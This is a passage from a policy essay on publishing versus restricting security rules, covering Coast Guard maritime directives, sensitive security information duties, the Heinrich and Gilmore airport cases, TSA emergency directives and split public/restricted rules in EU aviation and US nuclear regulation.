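An owner may appeal a Captain of the Port's decision to the District Commander and then to the Commandant's office, according to FindLaw's copy of the regulation, *Right to appeal*. The eCFR's *§ 1.03-15 General* gives the owner 30 days to file in writing. The decision stays in force during the appeal unless the Commandant or a District Commander suspends it.

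An appeal within the agency works reasonably well for local disputes, such as a Captain's refusal to accept an equivalent measure. It helps much less when an owner objects to the directive itself, because the Commandant or a delegate issued it. Decisions by the Commandant's prevention policy office are final within the agency, so the owner can then only sue, and the restricted text complicates the lawsuit.

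### What a recipient must do with the text

Owners who obtain a directive also take on duties for the document under TSA's *49 CFR 1520*, which lists 16 kinds of SSI. Besides directives, the list includes security plans, vulnerability assessments, threat information, screening procedures and training materials. It also includes Coast Guard circulars related to maritime security, although the agency published circular 01-20. TSA can exempt material from the list in writing, and either TSA or the Coast Guard can later decide that a document no longer qualifies.

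Covered persons include the owners of ships and terminals that need security plans, their employees and contractors, members of port security committees, and trade associations that have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Each must also have a need to know, which arises when a person carries out, trains for or supervises security work that the government has required or recommended, or gives a covered person legal or technical advice about security requirements. The government may require a background check before giving access, or limit a particular document to a narrower group.

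A crane owner could therefore show the directive to the engineer who has to change the crane's settings and to the company's lawyer, but not to a customer who wants to know whether the terminal is safe. The manufacturer's technicians may know best how to close a remote connection, but the Coast Guard is concerned that someone could exploit that kind of access. The general rule allows contractors to see SSI when they need it, but the government could exclude a particular contractor by using its power to limit a document to a narrower group.

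Anyone holding SSI must keep it in a locked desk, cabinet or room when it is unattended. Each page of a paper copy must carry the words "SENSITIVE SECURITY INFORMATION" at the top and a warning at the bottom. The holder must refer outside requests for the information to the government, report any leak promptly and destroy the text when it is no longer needed for the security work. Anyone who receives unmarked SSI must add the marking and tell the sender. For a breach, the Department of Homeland Security can impose a civil penalty or order the holder to retrieve the disclosed information.

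These duties also protect what owners send to the government. One commenter on the 2020 circular worried that describing a company's computer defenses in its security plan would make them easier to attack. The Coast Guard answered that security plans are SSI and that it does not release them. The same protection makes the 2025 rule workable, because anyone can read the rule while each port's plan for meeting it stays restricted.

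### What the crane notices reveal and withhold

The notices of the two crane directives are short but give the public a fair idea of the problem. Chinese companies made nearly 80% of the ship-to-shore cranes at American ports. These cranes are designed to be controlled, serviced and programmed remotely, which the Coast Guard thought could leave them open to attack. It also cited intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure. Before issuing the first directive, it consulted the Departments of State, Defense, Transportation and Homeland Security, TSA, the federal cybersecurity agency and the office that coordinates maritime intelligence.

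Neither notice describes the measures, the deadline for completing them or the intelligence in any detail. The second, the U.S. Coast Guard's *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (2024), says that the directive's requirements are in addition to the earlier ones but doesn't explain what had proved insufficient in the nine months between the two directives.

The general description probably helps an attacker little, since people who buy, repair or compete to sell these cranes already know that remote servicing exists. Owners can learn from it why they should ask for the directive, and Congress and the ports' customers can see the scale of the problem. Some of what the notices leave out is clearly sensitive. For instance, a saboteur could use a published deadline to estimate how long the weakest cranes would stay vulnerable, and a complete list of required measures to identify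 defenses the Coast Guard had not asked for.

The case for withholding all of the measures is weaker, because some similar measures are already public. The 2025 rule requires owners to change default passwords and to use multifactor authentication (at least two kinds of proof of identity) on machinery controls that people can reach remotely. The transport department's advisory includes advice on isolating the crane network. Secrecy can protect only what the directives add to such measures. It also makes the text harder to get for owners of the remaining cranes, roughly a fifth of the total. Their cranes may have similar remote connections, but the directives do not apply to them, and they would have to persuade a Captain of the Port that they need the text.

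### Nineteen years of the piracy directive

In February 2006, the Coast Guard announced Directive 104-6, a restricted order for American ships in waters where attacks are common. Shipowners had to copy its performance standards into their ships' security plans, the trade publication Marine Link reported at the time.

After Somali pirates attacked American ships in spring 2009, the Coast Guard issued a new version of Maritime Security Directive 104-6 on May 11, according to Marine Link's *CG Issues Maritime Security Directive 104-6* (2009). Professional Mariner reported that ships' plans had to meet the new standards by May 25. A rule with a public comment period could not have imposed new duties in two weeks.

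According to the notices, one later version of the directive added industry practices that had worked against attacks, another clarified what ships should do at anchor, and the fifth revision, in January 2011, responded to pirates' spread into the Indian Ocean. Before issuing the fifth revision, the Coast Guard consulted 17 federal bodies, listed in the Federal Register's *Maritime Security Directive 104-6 (Rev 5)* (2011). The list includes no shipowners, although owners had influenced the content indirectly through the industry practices.

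The directive bound only American ships, but foreign ships in the same waters faced the same pirates. The U.S. Coast Guard therefore published a version without the sensitive parts, *Port Security Advisory (2-09)(Rev 3)* (2011), and suggested that foreign owners consider the same measures. The surprisingly detailed public version advises ships to keep to 16 knots or more if they can, send position reports at least every six hours, prepare a refuge where the crew can hide, and fit the bridge with locks that automatic gunfire cannot open. American ships near the Horn of Africa had to carry extra security guards, armed or unarmed depending on a Coast Guard-approved assessment.

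A public version can fall behind the order it summarizes. In January 2011, the Coast Guard updated this advisory to refer to the latest directive and noted that it had made no other changes. The new directive contained additional guidance for the Indian Ocean, so readers of the advisory could not learn everything the agency was ordering.

The advice on radio signals shows why the Coast Guard wanted to be able to change the text quickly. In 2011 it recommended that ships always keep their Automatic Identification System, which broadcasts a ship's name, position and speed, switched on. The advisory explained that current intelligence did not support the idea that pirates used the system to find targets. By January 2025 the dangerous waters included the Red Sea, and the ninth revision added provisions for reducing ships' electronic transmissions. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Revisions to Maritime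 Security (MARSEC) Directive 104–6* (2025) lists the identification system as an example of such transmissions but does not describe the new provisions. Advice that was sound against one adversary may be dangerous against another, and adversaries can learn what the agency has noticed from a public text that explains its intelligence.

The directive was still in force in 2026. The U.S. Department of Transportation's public advisory on Iranian attacks, *2026-004-Persian Gulf, Strait of Hormuz, and Gulf of Oman* (2026), stated that American ships must comply with it and listed where owners could request a copy.

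### Public security codes and public orders

The main international rules on shipping security are public. Governments adopted the International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code at the International Maritime Organization in December 2002, and it took effect in July 2004. Part A sets mandatory requirements, such as security plans, and Part B gives guidance on meeting them. When the United States incorporated the code into its regulations by reference, the Coast Guard let anyone inspect the documents at its headquarters. Publishing the code does little harm because it describes how to assess and plan security, while the facts about a particular ship are in that ship's own plan.

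The distinction between the two parts is less firm than their labels suggest. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Implementation of National Maritime Security Initiatives* (2003) called Part B "an essential element" of compliance with American law and said that inspectors would take it into account when they examined foreign ships' plans. A foreign owner who treated Part B as optional could therefore run into trouble in an American port. The Coast Guard's *Final Rule* (2025) covers only American ships, but it announced that inspectors would look harder at foreign ships for signs of poor cybersecurity and might detain them or refuse them entry. Owners can tell whether advice is optional in practice by finding out what inspectors check.

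Some governments also publish orders that respond to a current threat. In its 2026 message *The Persian Gulf, Strait of Hormuz*, the Danish Maritime Authority kept Danish ships in those waters at level 3, the highest of the ISPS Code's three alert levels. It gave the area's boundaries by latitude and longitude and added that ports there, except those in Iran, remained at level 1. The American notice of January 2025 mentions that the northern limit of the Red Sea's high-risk waters has moved but omits the new position. The comparison is imperfect because an alert level reveals less than a list of measures, but Denmark's example suggests that a government can often publish where an order applies and how serious the threat is while each ship keeps its response private.

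The 2003 American regulations show that binding rules can also be issued quickly and publicly. Congress passed the underlying law in November 2002 and waived the usual notice-and-comment requirement. The Coast Guard nevertheless held seven public meetings, then published temporary rules on July 1, 2003, with immediate effect. It took comments for the next month and planned to issue a final version before the temporary rules expired that November. It asked commenters to describe their concerns without security-sensitive details, because every comment would go into a public file.

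### When to advise, when to order and when to publish a rule

Advice is enough when readers already have a strong reason to act and only need to know what to do. The reason may be an existing duty, as with the 2020 circular, or self-preservation. The 2026 advisory on the Persian Gulf recommended that ships stay 30 nautical miles from American warships, to avoid being mistaken for a threat, and keep close to Oman when sailing east through the Strait of Hormuz. Captains at risk of a missile strike have little need for the threat of a fine. Advice also suits a group of sites so varied that one instruction would be wrong for many of them, and it may be the only option for readers the author has no power to command.

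Advice works badly when much of the harm from skipping a precaution falls on people other than the one who would pay for it. A terminal owner weighs the cost of securing a crane against the terminal's own losses, but a stopped port also hurts factories and shops far inland. The uneven response to the International Maritime Organization's voluntary cyber guidelines is consistent with this. In such cases, a binding order is justified if the issuer knows who must act, can check that they have acted, and would leave people in danger by waiting for a public rule.

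The case for a binding instruction is stronger when the text is restricted. The invented pump example assumed that every operator who received the passage privately acted on it. If only half did, the benefit would fall from 0.3 units of harm avoided to 0.15, while the harm from leaks would stay at 0.1, because the risk of a leak depends on how many people hold the text and not on how many follow it. If fewer than a third acted, sending the passage would do more harm than good. An author who shares dangerous details should therefore usually require recipients to act on them, or at least to report what they have done.

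But urgency and secrecy are different reasons to issue a directive, and the Coast Guard's procedure doesn't separate them because it makes every directive SSI. If an order is urgent and its text wouldn't help an attacker, a published interim rule like the one of 2003 is better, provided the law allows the agency to skip the usual comment period. If only some of the text would help an attacker, the agency can issue the directive alongside a public version, as it did against piracy, and update both together.

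A published rule should replace directives once the emergency has become permanent and the measures are general enough to publish. An agency could reasonably consider the change when it issues a second directive on the same subject. Rules take longer to put into effect and require a lot of compliance work. The U.S. Coast Guard (2025) estimated that its cybersecurity rule would cost industry and government about $1.2 billion. Owners had to report cyber incidents from July 2025 and train their staff by January 2026, but have until July 2027 to complete the first assessment and submit a plan. A directive can apply in the meantime. The wait also allows public comment, which led the Coast Guard to limit mandatory encryption to sensitive data and the search for weaknesses to critical systems.

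The rule has not replaced the crane directives, which owners still had to obey in 2026. There is a good argument for keeping part of them restricted, because a published rule cannot describe the connections on one make of crane without exposing them. The ordinary measures that also appear in the rule do not need to be in a restricted text. The piracy directive could be divided similarly. The duty to have an anti-piracy plan and a refuge for the crew has hardly changed and could go into a published regulation, while tactics that depend on current intelligence would stay in a directive that the Coast Guard can revise within weeks.

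Even a finished rule needs accompanying advice. In June 2026, the U.S. Coast Guard (2026) published guidance on how to decide which computer systems count as critical and how to request a waiver. The guidance included the statement "Use of this guidance is not mandatory." The Coast Guard also asked owners not to submit complete cybersecurity plans until further notice. In July, its *33 Code of Federal Regulations, Part 101, Subpart F* (2026) addressed companies with older security waivers, which the agency had granted after assessing the threats at the time.

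## Checking whether an unpublished rule can fairly bind

The Coast Guard's crane directives require companies to take measures the public cannot read about. Critics call such rules secret law, and an agency that wants to issue a restricted order needs to know how much of their criticism applies to that order.

In *Secret Law*, the law professor Jonathan Manes (2018) counts a text as law, whatever its title, if it sets general rules that the officials concerned treat as binding. An order to carry out one particular action does not count. He calls a law secret if the general public has no official access to it, even when Congress, the courts or a few companies have copies. By that definition the crane directives are secret law, although the owners they bind can get the text.

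Elizabeth Goitein (2016), in *The New Era of Secret Law*, a report for the Brennan Center for Justice at New York University, used a similar definition and tried to measure how common the practice is. The United States made 807 secret agreements with other countries between 2004 and 2014, 42% of its international agreements. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose interpretations of the law bind the rest of the executive branch, classified at least a fifth of the opinions it issued between 1998 and 2013. Goitein warned that her figures were incomplete because agencies keep no systematic record of their own secrecy. Her totals also don't show how many of these texts needed to be secret.

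### The argument against secret law

The argument begins with the premise that people can follow only the rules they can know. A driver stopped by the police can look up what the officer may ask and what happens to people who refuse. Manes contrasts this with American terrorist watch lists. According to documents that journalists published in 2014, the government had listed about 680,000 people as known or suspected terrorists. For years officials would say only that they needed a "reasonable suspicion" to add a name, but not what they had to suspect the person of doing or what would get a name removed.

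In one case, an FBI agent misunderstood a form and put a Stanford graduate student on the No-Fly List by mistake. The government fought her lawsuit, and the error came out only at trial. The court ruled eight years after she filed. Publishing the criteria would not have prevented the agent's mistake, but she could have pointed out much earlier that she did not meet them.

Publication also lets outsiders check officials. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, a 2001 surveillance law, allowed the FBI to demand records that were relevant to an investigation. A court that meets in secret to approve intelligence surveillance accepted that this covered the records of almost every domestic phone call. Civil-liberties groups could read the statute but not the interpretation, so they spent years campaigning about library records instead. Members of Congress could in principle see the interpretation, but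 access was so restricted that few learned what it allowed. Representative Jim Sensenbrenner, one of the law's original sponsors, said later that he would not have voted to renew it in 2011 if he had known.

The last part of the argument is that mistakes in an unpublished rule survive because few people can find them. Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, leaked details of the telephone program in 2013. Computer scientists soon showed that its rules probably let analysts search the calling histories of millions of people, although the government had reason to suspect only a few thousand phone numbers. Lawyers raised constitutional objections that the secret court had apparently never considered. In 2012 the Senate had voted 54 to 37 against requiring the court's significant opinions to be made public, but in 2015 Congress passed a similar requirement and narrowed the program.

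This is good evidence that secrecy kept critics away from the real problem, but weaker evidence that publication usually improves the law. Manes reports that Congress endorsed several controversial programs once they became public, including the military commissions that President George W. Bush had set up on his own authority and the Supreme Court had struck down. Still, when a legislature knowingly approves a program, voters can hold its members responsible.

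### Secrecy that the critics accept

Neither author wants the government to publish everything. Goitein accepts that it may hide how it carries out a law, but thinks it should rarely need to hide the rule itself. She argues that rules give general directions, so they do not contain the names, dates, targets or sources that make an operation sensitive. Officials often mix such details into their legal opinions, but they could keep them separate if they knew they would have to publish the reasoning. The secret surveillance court has written some recent opinions this way.

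Manes accepts more secrecy. He thinks the government can often publish the limits of its powers without harm, but may have good reason to withhold very detailed rules, such as those for installing a particular surveillance tool. He also takes seriously the fear that publishing a rule will help people evade it. Tax officials, for instance, do not want cheats to know how they choose whom to audit. But almost any rule helps somebody evade something, and nearly every American police force publishes its use-of-force policy even though a criminal could exploit it. Manes would therefore accept this reason for secrecy only if the activity is especially easy to evade, evasion would defeat its purpose rather than make the work a little harder, and knowing the rule would really help people evade it.

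He rejects secrecy that protects nothing. For example, the government for years withheld its legal opinions on the targeted killing of terrorism suspects while officials discussed the strikes with reporters. He also rejects the idea that officials may hide a rule because the public would wrongly oppose it.

Manes judges a particular secret law by how strongly it affects people outside the government, how unexpected it is, how much detail the government has disclosed, how long the secrecy will last and how few people know. The crane directives do fairly well on most of these points because the Coast Guard announced them and gave its reasons. They do worse on duration, since they were still in force in 2026.

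Goitein's claim that rules contain no sensitive details fits surveillance law better than transport security, where a rule such as a crane directive may have to identify the weakness owners must fix.

### What the recipient's copy settles

Agencies have a good argument that an owner who receives a directive can obey it even if the government has not published it. The owner has what lawyers call actual notice, meaning that the owner knows the rule. Few people have read the statutes that bind them, so a crane owner who has the directive is better informed than most taxpayers.

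American law gives this reply some support. The Federal Register Act of 1935 requires the government to publish orders that apply to the general public. Burke, Wilcox, Goldstein and colleagues (2006) quoted one of its provisions in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear an airline passenger's case. Under that provision, such an order is not valid against "a person who has not had actual knowledge of it" until the government files it for public inspection. The wording implies that an unfiled order can be valid against someone who has actual knowledge of it.

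The reply works less well for people who are affected by a directive but never receive it. Suppose a directive requires an airport to search its staff at random. If a guard orders a baggage handler to empty her bag, she cannot tell whether the guard is following the directive or exceeding it, because only the airport has the text. The crane directives require nothing of a family living beside a container port, but the family cannot find out whether the port's precautions are adequate or whether inspectors enforce them.

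Actual notice is therefore a good answer to a fairness objection from a company that has the text, but a poor one when the objection comes from its workers, customers or neighbors. Courts in Europe and the United States have reached opposite results in cases where an airport turned away a passenger under a rule the passenger could not read.

### The tennis rackets at Vienna airport

On September 25, 2005, security staff at Vienna's airport stopped Gottfried Heinrich because they considered the tennis rackets in his cabin baggage to be prohibited articles. He boarded the aircraft with them anyway, and security staff ordered him off. Heinrich asked an Austrian tribunal to declare this treatment illegal. The tribunal asked the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, whether a regulation can bind anyone if part of it has never appeared in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes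 its laws.

In 2002 the EU adopted a regulation on aviation security and published it with a general list of prohibited articles. The "bludgeons" category included blackjacks, billy clubs, and "baseball clubs or similar instruments". Readers could reasonably disagree about whether a tennis racket is similar to a baseball club. In 2003 the European Commission, the EU's executive, adopted a second regulation with detailed measures to implement the first. It put all the measures in an annex, which it amended many times and never published. In the published introductions to two of the amendments, the Commission stated that passengers needed clear information about prohibited articles.

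The 2002 regulation required the Commission to withhold some kinds of measure, which Judge Timmermans (2009) listed in *Gottfried Heinrich*: performance criteria and acceptance tests for equipment, detailed procedures containing sensitive information, and detailed criteria for exemption from security measures. National authorities could pass these on only to people with a need to know.

Before the judges of the European Court of Justice decide a difficult case, an independent adviser called an Advocate General proposes a solution. In April 2008, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston proposed that the court declare the 2003 regulation non-existent, as though nobody had ever adopted it. According to the court's press release, *Advocate General Sharpston Suggests That the Implementing Regulation on Aviation Security* (2008), she reasoned that the treaty's duty to publish regulations had no exceptions,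 and that lawmakers could easily escape it if they could move the substance of a law into an unpublished annex.

Sharpston also found a "fundamental absurdity" in the Commission's position. In January 2004 the Commission had issued a press release describing some of the prohibited articles. If the list was secret, the Commission had broken its own secrecy rule, and if it was not, the list should have been published in the Official Journal. Because the Commission had withheld the annex deliberately and repeatedly, she thought ordinary invalidity was too mild a response.

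The court's judgment of March 10, 2009, was narrower. According to the European Court of Justice's *A List of Articles Prohibited on Board Aeroplanes Cannot Be Enforced* (2009), the annex had "no binding force in so far as it seeks to impose obligations on individuals". The judges declined to say what the unpublished annex contained, but they thought the Commission's wording implied that it had changed the list of prohibited articles. Such a list did not fall into any of the secret categories, so if the annex had changed it, the regulation was invalid for that reason as well. It made no difference whether the rule addressed passengers directly or told governments to impose it on them.

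The holding left in place anything the annex may have told airport authorities about matters such as testing their detectors. Sharpston's proposal would presumably have removed the legal basis for those instructions too. It would have punished the Commission more severely, but airports might have lost common security standards because of a fault that concerned only what passengers had been told. The court's solution fits the wrong done to Heinrich more closely than Sharpston's.

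The treaty let the EU lawfully issue restricted orders. Sharpston (2008) explained in *Gottfried Heinrich* that regulations had to appear in the Official Journal, but a decision addressed to particular recipients took effect when the EU notified them. An EU institution could therefore bind a named company with an unpublished text. It could not bind a whole class of people by adopting a regulation and handing out private copies, because the court's reasoning about publication covered companies as well as individuals.

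### An identification rule that passengers could not read

John Gilmore, an early employee of Sun Microsystems, had tried a similar challenge in the United States and lost. On July 4, 2002, he went to Oakland airport to fly to Washington, where he planned to protest against the rule that airline passengers must show identification. He refused to show any to Southwest Airlines staff. A ticket clerk guessed that the rule came from the Federal Aviation Administration, a gate employee said it was a government law, and a supervisor said it was the airline's policy.

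Gilmore left and tried United Airlines in San Francisco. A sign at the counter read that passengers "must present identification", and a ticket agent told him there was no way around it. United's head of ground security told him he could fly without identification if he accepted a more intensive search. Gilmore refused to let the staff search his bag by hand, so he could not fly. Another security employee told him that the rule was in government security directives, which the employee could not disclose. The employee said that the directives changed as often as weekly and differed from airport to airport.

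Gilmore sued, arguing that the government could not penalize him under a law he had never seen. TSA's directives are sensitive security information, and the trial judge dismissed the case without reading the directive at issue. The appeals court ordered the government to submit it under seal, then read it without showing it to Gilmore or his lawyers. In *Gilmore v. Gonzales*, Judge Richard Paez (2006) rejected the challenge for the court. He held that Gilmore had actual notice because airline staff had told him about the rule and how to comply with it. Gilmore relied on a Supreme Court precedent on vague laws, but that case concerned a criminal statute, whereas this policy only kept him off the aircraft. The judges also found that the directive set clear standards for airline staff and applied to every passenger, which left little room for arbitrary treatment.

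Gilmore could not test the finding about clear standards because he never saw the document behind it. The finding about notice has a visible weakness, because Judge Paez counted the sign at United's counter as part of the notice and the sign was wrong. The directive let passengers accept a search instead of showing identification. Burke and colleagues, who represented Gilmore, argued that secrecy misled the public generally, because airports told millions of travelers that they had to show identification when they had another choice.

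The government's lawyers responded in the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition* (2006) that due process allows oral notice and that staff at both airports had told Gilmore about the alternative. They also distinguished the law from the methods of enforcing it. They argued that passengers have a right to know that carrying a weapon onto an aircraft is a crime, but no right to know how the government looks for weapons, just as drug traffickers have no right to see the profile police use to spot them.

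That distinction is sound for instructions that staff can follow without a passenger's help, such as how to choose bags for a closer look. It doesn't fit an identification check, because passengers learn of the requirement when they are asked for a document. By 2004 TSA had also announced that airlines had to ask for identification, having judged that disclosing this would improve security. The government then described the search alternative in its brief to the appeals court, so it was withholding a text whose main demands on passengers it had already disclosed. The rest may have contained sensitive instructions to staff, but a redacted copy could have shown travelers whether the sign was accurate. In March 2006 TSA's website still said that passengers had to present photo identification. By September it said that people without it would face additional screening.

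The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the decision is consistent with Manes's conclusion that American law gives the executive branch enormous discretion to keep its rules secret.

Heinrich and Gilmore had both heard the rule from airport staff. The American judges found this sufficient because they asked only whether Gilmore had a reasonable opportunity to learn what he had to do. The European judges applied a treaty that required publication, so what the staff had told Heinrich could not replace the missing text. The European approach is better for passengers, because the American one makes them depend on whichever employee is at the desk to state the rule accurately. A crane owner has a weaker complaint than either man, because the owner can get the order in writing.

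### Public comment on a rule with restricted details

The situation of people like the baggage handler came before an American court, at least indirectly, in 2025. TSA feared that airport workers who enter secured areas unsearched could help terrorists or criminals get weapons onto aircraft. In October 2020 it proposed that large airports search workers at random and plan for equipment to detect explosives. It sent the proposal to airport operators as an amendment to their security programs and allowed only those operators to comment, within 60 days. TSA received comments from 170 operators and from trade organizations. Nearly all had concerns, and many thought TSA should do most of the screening itself. TSA adopted the amendment in April 2023 with few substantive changes.

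Several cities that run airports and the airports' trade association sued, and the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled for them on August 22, 2025. In *City of Billings v. Transportation Security Administration*, Chief Judge Srinivasan (2025) applied the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how American agencies make rules. Under the Act, an agency must normally publish a proposal and invite public comment before it creates a new duty, but not before it explains an existing one. The amendment created new duties because it told airports what they "must" do, had an effective date and carried civil penalties. TSA pointed to its own regulation, which allowed it to amend a security program after consulting the airport, but Srinivasan answered that an agency cannot use its regulations to escape a statute.

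TSA also argued that public comment would have had little value, because the rule mainly affected airports and TSA would probably have refused to disclose its plans anyway. The court answered that the Act does not let an agency skip consultation merely because it assumes it has little to learn. Comments exist partly to correct such assumptions. TSA had overlooked the workers whom guards would search, and those workers might have had useful comments.

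Srinivasan did not explain how people can comment on details that an agency withholds, but the Act makes commenting easier than TSA implied, because a notice may describe the subjects and issues involved instead of printing the proposed rule. TSA could have announced that it planned random searches of workers and their belongings without revealing which doors guards would watch or how often. Workers would then have known enough to raise problems such as delays at the start of a shift or the handling of medical devices.

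The court left open whether TSA may still consult privately when it adjusts one airport's program, and it noted that an agency can skip public comment if it shows "good cause", which TSA had not tried to do. The judges struck down the amendment but withheld their mandate, the formal order that puts a judgment into effect, because the searches had been in place since September 2023 and ending them at once might create a security risk. The court will issue the mandate when TSA adopts a rule by the proper procedure or tells the court that it no longer needs one. Until then, TSA must report its progress every 60 days.

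This protects airports from a sudden gap, but workers remain subject to searches under a rule the court found unlawful, with no set end date. A fixed deadline, which TSA could have asked to extend, would have given the agency a stronger reason to hurry. If TSA showed a replacement only to airports, it would repeat the original mistake, because the people the court said should have had a chance to comment would again be unable to read the proposal.

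### Emergency orders

One day before the *City of Billings* decision, the federal appeals court in Chicago allowed TSA to skip public comment on its cybersecurity directives for railroads. TSA first issued these in October 2022 and has renewed them every year. They require certain railroads to separate their computer networks, monitor them continuously and install security updates promptly. TSA estimated that a similar permanent program would cost freight railroads about $100 million a year. Two of the railroads, which do business as CN, challenged the directives in court.

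TSA relied on a statute that lets it issue a regulation or directive without notice when its head determines that transport security requires immediate action. CN argued that an emergency is sudden, like a fire or a flood, and that a threat lasting years cannot be one. Judge Kirsch (2025), in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Transportation Security Administration*, found this intuitively appealing but held that the statute gives TSA wide discretion. He noted that the COVID-19 emergency lasted three years and that a national emergency over Iran has lasted since 1979. TSA had also updated each directive to reflect new intelligence. The court also rejected CN's demand for a cost-benefit analysis, because the statute requires TSA to consider the costs of a "regulation" and that provision does not mention directives.

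The public could learn a good deal about these directives. Kirsch quoted them at length and did not rely on the classified material that TSA had submitted. CN complained that it had no chance to comment before they took effect.

Congress provided that emergency directives lapse after 90 days unless the Transportation Security Oversight Board ratifies them. The board's members come from seven parts of the executive branch, including the Department of Homeland Security, to which TSA belongs. The judges took the board's repeated approval as a sign that the government agreed on the need for the directives. But they found no public record that the board had ratified the May 2025 version, and presumed that it had because neither side said otherwise. The notice of an earlier ratification, from July 2024, had appeared almost six months late. Outsiders who cannot see whether the board has acted have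 little reason to be reassured by this check, even if the board does its work well.

On January 20, 2026, the D.C. court that decided *City of Billings* upheld a TSA emergency order on airport cybersecurity. TSA proposed cybersecurity measures for certain large airports in August 2022 and received hundreds of comments. It withdrew the proposal that November for more discussion with the industry, then imposed much the same measures as an emergency amendment in March 2023. Airports had 30 days to list their critical computer systems and 90 days to submit a plan for protecting them. The board that runs Spokane's airport objected that the measures were costly, left too little time and went beyond TSA's powers.

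Judge Rao (2026), in *Spokane Airport Board v. Transportation Security Administration*, held that TSA's authority over aviation security includes cyberattacks and that its response was reasonable. Like the Chicago judges, the court looked at classified evidence but relied only on the public record. It refused to consider several of Spokane's arguments because nobody had raised them with TSA first. One was that the oversight board should have ratified the amendment. Rao observed that if Spokane had made that point in time, TSA could have asked for approval at the board's April 2023 meeting.

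This rule is reasonable for an airport, which has the text and can afford lawyers, but it would be harsh on someone who never saw the order. The statute excuses people who had a "reasonable ground" for not objecting earlier. A worker who could not read the order would seem to have one, but neither cybersecurity case tested that.

Together, these decisions give an agency a reason to call its next rule an emergency. TSA lost the case over worker searches, where it claimed no exception, and won both cybersecurity cases, where it claimed one. The emergency label looks doubtful for the airport measures, since seven months passed between the first proposal and the emergency amendment. Kirsch wrote that directives are probably the wrong tool for permanent programs and noted that TSA had proposed an ordinary rule for railroads in November 2024. TSA had not finished that rule when he ruled nine months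 later.

### Questions to answer before issuing a restricted rule

An unpublished rule can fairly bind a company that has the text and a real opportunity to contest it. It cannot fairly bind passengers or workers until the agency tells them, accurately and in writing, what they have to do. An official can check a draft against five questions:

1. Whom does the rule bind? The answer should include people who must change their behavior because a company applies the rule to them. The agency should publish the part that they have to follow.
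2. Who has the text? The agency should send it to every company that must comply and give front-line staff a written summary they can show the public. Southwest's employees gave Gilmore three accounts of where one rule came from.
3. Who else does the rule affect? Neighbors, customers and the owners of similar equipment may need to know its subject and purpose even if they have no duties under it.
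4. Who can object, and when? If delay would be dangerous, the agency can take comments after the rule takes effect and set a date for replacing it. It should also warn recipients that a court may ignore any objection they have not first raised with the agency.
5. Who reviews the rule? The reviewer should be independent of the agency and able to read the full text. If judges have to read it in private, the agency should give the other side a redacted copy or let a lawyer with security clearance argue against it. When a board approves an emergency order, the government should announce the approval within days.

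## Separating the public duty from the restricted detail

When only part of an instruction would help an attacker, its author can split it into a published part and an annex restricted to the people who do the sensitive work. The published part usually states who must comply, what they must achieve, who enforces the rule and how to appeal. The annex contains details an attacker could plan around, such as detector alarm thresholds, known weaknesses, inspection methods and each site's security plan.

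Publishing the duty and restricting the detail avoids having to publish everything or nothing, but whoever writes the rules still has to decide whether the restricted annex is law or only advice. European airport rules, American nuclear rules and the international aviation treaty differ on this.

### European airports

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2015/1998* (November 2015) contains the EU's main rules on airport security. It fills 142 pages of the Official Journal and applies directly in every member state. The European Commission put the sensitive measures in a separate decision, C(2015) 8005, addressed to the member states' governments, and said in the regulation's introduction that this decision should not be published.

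The legal form matters because the court held in Heinrich that an unpublished annex to a regulation could not bind individuals. A decision can bind the governments it addresses without being published, and those governments must then put it into effect at their airports.

The published regulation lists the methods that airports may use to screen staff, including hand searches, metal detectors and sniffer dogs. Dogs may only supplement other methods or alternate unpredictably with them. Where airports check staff at random, a national authority sets the frequency after assessing the risk. The passage ends by making staff screening subject to "additional provisions" in the unpublished decision. The rules on access, identity cards and vehicle searches end with similar sentences, so readers can see which subjects have unpublished provisions.

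The decision's existence is also public. EFTA's public database lists *Commission Implementing Decision C(2015)8005* by title and shows that it is in force in the European Economic Area, which extends much EU law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU legislation, recorded that the Commission kept the draft of one amendment off the public register of committee documents. Legislators could still check the draft, because the Commission made it available to the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit.

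### American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civilian reactors, defines the kind of attack a plant's guards must be able to defeat, called the "design basis threat". The published version, which the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007) updated after the attacks of September 11, 2001, requires plants to prepare for attackers who are willing to die, have help from an employee, and strike as one group or as several groups through different entrances. Plants must also prepare for vehicle bombs, attacks from the water and cyberattacks. The NRC left out the number of attackers, the size of the bomb and the exact weapons. Restricted "adversary characteristics documents" contain such details.

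Only people with clearance and a need to know may read these documents. Before the NRC finished the rule, it shared drafts with plant owners, their trade association and the states of New Jersey and Illinois.

The NRC maintains that the published rule contains every legal requirement and that the restricted documents only advise plant owners on how to comply. Owners probably have less freedom to ignore that advice than this suggests, because the NRC reviews each plant's security plan. An owner who prepared for a weaker attack than the documents describe would have to persuade the NRC, which wrote them, that the plan was adequate.

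This arrangement lets the NRC revise the details when intelligence changes, as long as the revision stays within the published wording. Some members of the public called it secret rulemaking because the NRC could change what plants had to do without telling the public. Industry commenters wanted the NRC to make the documents part of the rule so that plant owners would have a say in later changes. The NRC refused because that would have turned guidance into law and might have forced it to publish the documents. It did agree to write an evaluation whenever a new threat led it to change them.

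Outside readers improved the published part of the rule. The proposed version described attackers operating as "one or more teams", and commenters noticed, without needing the restricted documents, that an owner could read "or" as a choice and prepare for only one team. The NRC doubted that the phrase was ambiguous but rewrote it to make clear that plants had to prepare for both a single group and several.

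Public Citizen, an advocacy group, challenged the rule together with a California citizens' group and the state of New York, mainly because it did not cover attacks from the air. They also argued that the NRC had improperly relied on information the public could not see. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected both arguments in *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009). Judge Cynthia Holcomb Hall wrote for the court that the Atomic Energy Act allows the NRC to withhold "safeguards information", the legal category for sensitive nuclear security details. Judge Sidney Thomas dissented about air attacks but agreed with her about secrecy. The ruling supports an agency that keeps its evidence secret, but it did not settle whether the restricted documents are in effect binding rules.

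### International aviation

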